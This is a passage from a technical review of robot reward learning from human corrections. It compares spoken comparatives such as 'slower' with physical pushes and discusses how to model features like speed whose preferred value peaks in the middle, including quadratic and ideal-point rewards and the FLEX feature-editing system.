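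The robot needed roughly three to six seconds per intervention to combine the signals: about one second for recording, one or two for transcription, and 0.4 to 1.5 for each of the two requests to the language model. A car may have passed the cone by then. A physical correction changes the motion immediately, even if the robot learns from it only later.

These studies show that words can improve learning from physical corrections, and that ordinary users' words work better with physical corrections than without them. But participants made the physical corrections in simulation with a SpaceMouse or steering wheel, rather than by pushing a real arm. A steering wheel allows far fewer kinds of accidental change than an arm with seven joints, so identifying the relevant feature might matter more on a real arm.

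### When people intervene and what they move

The timing of a physical correction can also indicate what the person wants. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put blocks into holes. It trains a model to predict when someone would intervene if the block belonged in a particular place, then uses the actual moment of intervention to infer where the person wanted the block to go.

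Timing helped when the robot knew only where the person had grasped the gripper and how they had started to move it. Combining timing with these clues gave better estimates than either source alone, unless the researchers included corrections from the last tenth of the motion. Once the person had let go, timing no longer helped, because people usually released the gripper very close to the goal. A push can therefore show the robot almost exactly where the person wants the gripper, which would be hard to convey with "farther left".

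Wang and colleagues also found that several features of the robot's motion together predicted interventions better than a standard model in which people intervene because the motion is inefficient. It is therefore risky for a robot to treat an intervention as a direct measure of how much reward its motion loses.

A follow-up, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), used 876 corrections from the same group to learn from the motion before and after each intervention. The robot assumes that the person prefers the corrected path to the one it had planned, and that its motion before the intervention was getting worse, either from the start or after an initial improvement. Comparisons from after the intervention were especially useful for inferring the goal, while those from before it were especially useful for predicting future corrections. Using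 both worked well for both purposes, including with people whose data the system had not trained on.

The comparisons from before the intervention don't depend on how the person corrected the robot, so they could also apply when somebody says "slower", if the robot allows for the time it takes to choose and say the word. The comparisons from after the intervention need a corrected motion, which a speaker doesn't supply.

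People can also give corrections by moving objects in the scene instead of moving the robot. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging a robot arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's posture, its distance from the table edge and the length of its path. Their method replays the same robot motion while a person moves objects in a virtual scene. The robot's speed and posture stay the same, so only the moved object can explain the correction.

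In one test, a cup stood next to the laptop, and the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. None of the models learned which object mattered from examples in which the arm moved. With examples in which the laptop moved, one model learned to avoid it, but the others did not learn this accurately. The researchers made all the examples themselves, and the models learned a new feature rather than a weight.

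"Farther from the laptop" also identifies the object and takes less effort than moving it, but moving it adds a distance. Ngui and colleagues suggest that a person could place an object exactly where the robot's motion becomes acceptable, which would show how much the preference matters relative to the robot's effort in moving. They have not yet tested this. Editing the scene wouldn't help much if someone wants the robot to slow down, because it doesn't change the robot's speed.

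### Testing words against pushes

None of these experiments compares a bare comparative with a push. A direct test would have people correct the same real robot arm by speech alone, by touch alone and by both. In the speech-only condition, the language model could receive the robot's planned motion, which the speaker has also seen, but must not receive any data from a push. All three conditions should use the same learning rule, with the best step size for each chosen in advance. Otherwise, one condition might perform best only because it takes larger steps.

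The tasks should include wrong speeds as well as wrong positions. Words are probably better for correcting speed and pushes for correcting position, so a test with only one kind of error would favour one signal. Some tasks should also make accidental changes likely, for example by having the arm carry a cup that tilts easily. The researchers should measure the time and effort spent on corrections as well as their number, because a word and a push differ in both. They should also check the learned weights in a new scene, where an error in the elbow weight, for example, could have larger effects.

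An extra condition would show what the words contribute when people both push the robot and speak to it. The robot would receive the same pushes, but the experimenters would replace every remark with "AHH!". If it learned just as well, the benefit would come from the language model's interpretation of the push. Another group of participants could use degree modifiers freely, to test whether phrases like "a bit slower" convey enough about the size of the change for spoken corrections to work as well as pushes.

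A smaller study could come first. Participants would mark on a list which features they wanted to change, then push the arm, and the researchers would measure how much every feature changed. If the unintended changes were usually much smaller than the intended ones, words would clarify little. If they were often as large, as with the sagging elbow, knowing which feature the person meant to change would help a robot learn more from a push.

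## Features people want neither more nor less of without limit

The user in the running example wants a moderate speed only because going faster reduces clearance. But people often want a moderate amount of a feature for its own sake. Someone following a guide robot down a corridor wants it to move at walking pace even when there is plenty of room. Speed is then a peaked feature, meaning more is better up to a point and worse beyond it. Interpreting "slower" as a direction therefore requires accounting for the preferred direction reversing at that point.

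### Two reasons to say "slower" and then "faster"

In the running example, one pair of positive weights explains both remarks, "slower" at speed 0.8 and "faster" at 0.45, because speed trades off against clearance.

The guide robot is different, because in an empty corridor its speed affects none of the other features it measures. Suppose the user says "slower" at speed 1.0 and "faster" at 0.3. The first remark requires a speed weight below 0, and the second requires one above 0. Discarding every weight that contradicts a remark therefore leaves none, and adjusting the weight by equal steps, first down and then up, returns it to where it started.

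A soft likelihood is more misleading. Opposite remarks pull the speed weight towards 0, and the estimate becomes more certain with each remark, so the robot treats speed as unimportant to a person who keeps correcting it. With a sharpness of 5 and no strong prior belief, the standard deviation of the estimate falls to about 0.13 after ten remarks split evenly between "slower" and "faster", and to about 0.06 after forty.

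### Adding the square of speed

The standard repair is to give the robot a second feature, the square of its speed v:

reward = a·v + b·v²

A slight increase in speed now changes the reward at the rate a + 2bv, which depends on how fast the robot is already going. The two remarks become

"slower" at 1.0: a + 2b < 0

"faster" at 0.3: a + 0.6b > 0

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves 1.4b < 0, so b must be negative and the reward must have a single peak. The peak is at v = −a/(2b), and the inequalities place it between 0.3 and 1.0. A robot that simply assumed the person had a preferred speed would infer the same limits. Each new remark can tighten one of these limits.

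Every remark is still a half-space constraint on the weights, but its direction now depends on the motion the user saw. For "slower", the coefficients of a and b are in the ratio 1 to 2 at full speed and 1 to 0.6 at speed 0.3. The robot therefore has to record how fast it was going when the user spoke.

The same applies to steps. Suppose the robot starts with a = 1 and b = 0, which makes full speed the best speed, and uses a step size of 0.5. "Slower" at speed 1.0 subtracts 0.5 from a and 1 from b, and the best speed becomes 0.25. "Faster" at 0.25 then adds 0.5 to a and 0.25 to b. The two changes to a cancel, but b is now −0.75, so the best speed is 0.67.

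When the robot interprets a correction by comparing its motion with an imagined one, the imagined change has to shrink as the robot gets close to the user's ideal. Suppose the change in speed is always 0.2. Then "slower" at 0.6 means that the user prefers 0.4 to 0.6, so with a symmetric peak the ideal must be below 0.5. By the same reasoning, "faster" at 0.5 puts the ideal above 0.6. A user whose ideal is 0.55 would truthfully make both remarks, but the robot's conclusions would contradict each other. Yang and colleagues' sentence vector for "slower" is the same at every speed, so a reward that is linear in their embedding could not use v² even if the embedding contained it.

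### A quadrotor that went too high

Jin and colleagues included squares from the start. Their arm's cost includes each joint angle and its square, and their quadrotor's cost does the same for each of its three coordinates. They recommend polynomial features like these when a designer doesn't know which features would be good. For height z, the terms θ₁z² + θ₂z are lowest at z = −θ₂/(2θ₁), so a robot that minimises this cost tends towards that height, other things being equal.

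In one participant's round with the quadrotor, the preferred height rose too far and came back down.

| Weights on height² and height | Preferred height | Participant's next correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0 | 0 m | "up", twice |
| 0.50 and −3.99 | 4.0 m | "down" |
| 0.52 and −1.89 | 1.8 m | a tilt |
| 0.60 and −2.22 | 1.9 m | a tilt |
| 0.65 and −2.67 | 2.1 m | none, because the flight succeeded |

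Without the squared term, the weight on height could only have favoured flying higher or flying lower. Directional corrections can therefore find a peak in the reward if the features allow for one.

Adding squared features doubles the number of weights, which makes the search harder. With the range and precision of Jin and colleagues' pendulum task, going from four weights to eight would raise the worst-case number of corrections from 55 to about 235, though people would need far fewer in practice.

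A squared term also assumes that 0.2 too fast is as bad as 0.2 too slow, which is wrong for someone carrying a full cup. This error matters only when the robot has to depart from the ideal speed for the sake of another feature, because when speed is the only concern, the robot moves at the ideal speed anyway.

Another cost comes from adding up features over time. For a motion with T steps and an ideal speed v*, the total penalty is

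Σ(v − v*)² = T × ((average speed − v*)² + variance of speed)

The robot therefore avoids both missing the target and varying its speed. This would suit someone walking behind it, but not someone who cares only about its average speed and would be happy for it to go faster on clear stretches.

Jin and colleagues keep the weights on squared terms in their cost positive, because otherwise the planner might have no best motion to find. This rules out preferring both extremes of a feature to the middle, as a user does with sideways position when passing an obstacle on either side is acceptable. Richer features could represent this preference, but Jin and colleagues warn that their method may fail if the user steers towards one acceptable motion in one round and a different one in the next.

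### A target fixed in advance

A designer can avoid the second weight by choosing the peak beforehand. Abi Nader and colleagues do this for their simulated car, whose speed feature is

1 − ((v − v_target) / v_target)²

The feature is 1 at the target speed and decreases above and below it. If the target is 50 km/h and the driver would rather do 40 on an empty road, no weight on this feature can make 40 the best speed. Any positive weight makes 50 the best speed, and a weight of 0 makes all speeds equal. A negative weight makes 50 the worst speed and favours both extremes, so standing still is as good as driving at 100.

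Learning makes the problem worse. When the driver slows the car from 50 to 40, the feature falls from 1 to 0.96, so the correction lowers the weight. The car's speed on the empty road does not change until the weight drops below 0, and then the car stops or races. If the car had been doing 60, slowing to 50 would have raised the feature and the weight. "Slower" should therefore push the weight in opposite directions above and below the target. Near traffic cones, other features might bring the speed down to 40, but this would not help on the next clear road.

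The experiments with QuickLAP could not reveal this problem. The speed weight was 5 in every driving scenario, compared with 20 or 40 for avoiding cones. None of the six scripted remarks asked for a different speed, and participants in the driving study saw the behaviour they were supposed to teach.

Fixed targets are reasonable when people agree on them. The same car's lane feature peaks at the centre of the lane, and few drivers would want to move that peak. But walking pace differs from person to person.

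### Learning the target

The robot could learn the target itself. In an ideal-point model, the reward depends on how far each feature is from the value the user wants:

reward = −k₁(Φ₁ − x₁)² − k₂(Φ₂ − x₂)² − …

The targets are x₁, x₂ and so on, and each k sets how much it matters to miss the corresponding target. A comparative about speed alone bounds the target at the speed just shown, so the robot can place the bound anywhere by choosing which motion to show. A choice between two motions puts the bound at their midpoint, so someone who prefers speed 0.3 to speed 1.0 must have a target below 0.65.

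Multiplying out one term shows how this model relates to the previous one:

−k(v − x)² = 2kx·v − k·v² − kx²

The last part is the same for every motion, so it doesn't affect which is best. The other parts give a weight of 2kx to speed and −k to its square. The ideal-point model is the quadratic reward in different coordinates, but it can be easier to learn. If the designer fixes every k, a robot with five features has five unknowns instead of ten, and each remark about a single feature is a half-space constraint on the targets. If the robot also has to learn the ks, the constraints are no longer linear, because k and x are multiplied together. It should then learn the two ordinary weights and calculate the target from them.

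The values chosen for the ks affect how the robot compromises between targets. Under the low shelf, the targets are 0.6 for speed and 0.8 for clearance. If both matter equally, the best motion has speed 0.50 and clearance 0.43. If the speed target matters four times as much, the best motion has speed 0.57 and clearance 0.41. The difference is small here, so a rough guess at the ks may be good enough.

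### Measuring the reason for the peak

A peak in one feature often comes from a trade-off between things the robot doesn't measure. Someone waiting for coffee wants it soon but unspilled. Suppose the time taken is proportional to 1/v and the risk of a spill to v²:

reward = −p/v − q·v²

The user always wants less of both features, but together they produce a best speed, given by v³ = p/(2q). With p = 0.432 and q = 1, the best speed is 0.6. If a half-empty cup makes spilling count a quarter as much, it rises to 0.95. A robot that had learned only a target speed of 0.6 would carry the half-empty cup as slowly as the full one.

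With these features, "slower" means the spill weight is too low relative to the time weight, which is an ordinary half-space constraint. This example best supports Ng and Russell's argument that features can supply whatever nonlinearity a linear reward needs. But the designer has to know why people want a moderate speed. If the reason is that fast arms are frightening, a spill feature will generalise badly.

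### Rewards that can take any shape

Designers who don't know where a feature's peaks are can include functions that peak at many different points. Xie and colleagues use radial basis functions this way for the safety limits in their drone and arm games. Each function is largest at one point and fades with distance from it, so a weighted sum can rise and fall almost anywhere. In the drone game, the functions covered the plane of the gate. In another test, five curved functions of an arm's position were enough to learn a limit around awkwardly shaped obstacles from 25 to 30 simulated corrections. Xie and colleagues suggest starting with a few features and adding more until the user is satisfied. But each function adds a weight to learn, and a correction in one place gives little information about the weights of functions centred elsewhere.

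Using a neural network for the reward, as Yang and colleagues do, removes the need to choose the shapes. But the geometry of cuts doesn't apply to the network's weights, so their convergence guarantee no longer holds. The network also needs more data. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* argues that robots can learn from the little feedback available during use only if they consider a small, low-dimensional set of rewards. After "slower" at 1.0 and "faster" at 0.3, a quadratic reward must have exactly one peak between those speeds. A flexible network could have several, and two remarks would not be enough to settle on one.

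### Noticing that the features are wrong

Before adding features, the robot has to notice that it needs them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* explains why tracking uncertainty isn't enough. A robot that does only this considers which of its hypotheses is correct, but not whether any of them is. The guide robot that grew confident in a speed weight of 0 made this mistake.

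The paper's remedy is to learn less from input that the features explain poorly. Suppose the guide robot has heard "slower" five times at a speed of 1.0 and "faster" five times at 0.3. The best single weight is 0, which gives each remark a probability of 0.5 and all ten together about 0.001. A quadratic reward with b = −1 and a peak at 0.65 gives each remark a probability of 0.97 and all ten together 0.74. Some of this advantage comes from having an extra weight to adjust, but a ratio of more than 700 to one is too large to dismiss for that reason.

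Learning less from a correction protects the weights from a bad update, but the robot still moves at the wrong speed. To fix this, it has to ask the user what is wrong or try a new feature.

The boundary check that Xie and colleagues use for empty weight sets is less appropriate here because its guarantee assumes that suitable weights exist outside the initial range. When a feature is missing, suitable weights may not exist anywhere. Their test case met the assumption because one true weight was 1 and the range stopped at 0.8.

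In the running example, ordinary weights can match any wanted speed within one scene, so neither check would detect a missing peak until something like the shelf changed the trade-off.

### Editing the feature set from language

FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, uses the user's words to change the list of features. The researchers treat language as a good source for which features matter and demonstrations as a better source for their weights. After each correction, the language model GPT-4o can make three kinds of edit, always in the same order:

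1. ADD checks whether the existing features account for the remark. If they don't, the model names a new feature and writes the code that measures it.
2. GENERALIZE looks for the intention behind the remark and broadens features to match. A feature for distance from a laptop might become one for distance from any electronic device.
3. MASK considers the features one at a time and removes those that seem irrelevant.

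The robot then learns weights for the new list from demonstrations. In seven grid-world tests, each needing a different combination of edits, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible reward. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that could only remove them from a long list scored as low as 0.43. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list at once scored between 0.64 and 0.99. When the researchers ran each operation separately 105 times, ADD made the wrong edit in 8.6% of trials, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%.

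Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm carrying coffee, a candle or a bowling ball. They rated FLEX higher on task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended changes than the method that only adds features. Its clearest advantage over the method that only removes features was in understanding intent. The differences in ease of use were not significant.

In one test sequence, a phone lies across a laptop, and a robot that has learned to avoid laptops also avoids the phone. Its behaviour looks right until somebody removes the laptop, so the wrong feature can go unnoticed. Similarly, a trade-off between features can hide a preference that peaks at an intermediate value.

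FLEX, however, was designed to correct feature lists that are incomplete, cluttered or too specific, not to find peaks. A robot that measures speed but assumes faster is always better has the right feature but gives it the wrong shape. When the user says "slower", ADD would probably treat the remark as already covered by the speed feature and leave the list unchanged. The prompts also specify features based on the robot's position relative to objects, which makes the model less likely to propose a feature such as closeness to walking pace.

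In FLEX's sample code for the arm, distance from an object matters only within a margin of 0.4. This margin is a target fixed in advance, so if a user says "farther" when the arm is already outside it, no weight will move the arm away. FLEX also doesn't use what "Stay even further away from the laptop" implies about weights, which the researchers list as a limitation.

A fourth edit, which nobody has tested, could handle peaks by adding the square of speed as a feature, or by replacing speed with its distance from a learned target. FLEX already has most of what this would need. The language model receives the history of corrections, so it could detect "slower" followed by "faster", and GENERALIZE already replaces a feature's code with a new version.

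### Slower only near people

Sometimes the peak itself moves. Suppose a user says "slower" at speed 0.6 when the robot is passing a person, and "faster" at 0.6 when the hall is empty. The quadratic reward can't fit both remarks, because the best speed would have to be below 0.6 and above it. The robot needs a feature that connects speed with the situation. Let n be 1 near people and 0 elsewhere:

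reward = a·v + b·v² + c·n·v

The remarks now require a + 1.2b + c < 0 near people and a + 1.2b > 0 elsewhere, so c must be negative. With a = 1.6, b = −1 and c = −1, the one extra weight, c, is enough to move the best speed from 0.8 in the empty hall to 0.3 near people.

It is hard to know which situations to include. Multiplying five features and their squares by each of four kinds of situation would give 40 products, and a robot could hardly learn all their weights from a few corrections.

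The user can narrow the choice by saying "slower near people". Abi Nader and colleagues say that a similar remark, "slow down near schools", concerns speed and not the lane or route. But their car has no feature for schools, so learning from this remark would change the speed weight everywhere. ADD seems well suited to supplying the missing feature, since the user has named it. If the user says only "slower", the robot would have to guess whether the person, the full cup or the narrow doorway prompted the correction.

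As with the low shelf, the speed a user wants can change between scenes while the user's weights stay the same. The robot should check whether an ordinary trade-off explains the change before it adds a product of features.

### Telling a peak from a trade-off

The most direct test is to change only the speed. In the running example, the robot could show two motions with clearance 0.4, one at speed 0.6 and one at 0.9. Neither uses all the available room, so the robot can move faster without losing clearance. A user with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 should prefer the faster motion, while a user whose ideal speed is 0.6 should prefer the slower one.

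The robot should ask the user to choose between the two motions rather than wait for a correction. Someone who says "slower" about a single motion may expect the robot to use the room it gains to move higher. With a sharpness of 5, the user with linear weights would pick the faster motion 71% of the time. If the other user picked the slower motion equally often, the robot would need about eight such choices to reach odds of 20 to 1 on which kind of user it has.

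Other explanations call for different comparisons.

| Cause of "slower" and then "faster" | Same clearance, different speeds | Same motion shown again later |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | The user prefers the fastest | Same answer |
| Peak | The user prefers a middling speed | Same answer |
| Peak that depends on the situation | The preferred speed differs between situations | Same answer if the situation is the same |
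| Change of mind | The preferred speed differs before and after the change | The answer changes and stays changed |
| Noise | Answers vary, mostly in close calls | The answer sometimes changes, with no trend |

A robot could get much of this evidence from ordinary corrections if it stored the motion, the time and the scene with each one. If "slower" and "faster" remarks divide cleanly by the robot's speed, that suggests a peak or a trade-off. If they divide by scene, that suggests the preference depends on the situation. If they divide by time, the user may have changed their mind. Many learning methods don't account for changes of mind. QuickLAP, for example, assumes that preferences stay the same throughout an interaction.

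But speed and time are hard to separate in a typical session. If a robot starts too fast and then slows down too much, the user will say "slower" early and "faster" late, whether they have a peak, are making a trade-off or have changed their mind. To separate speed from time, the robot can repeat its first motion at the end of the session. If the user still says "slower", they probably haven't changed their mind, and the robot can then test speed with clearance held fixed.
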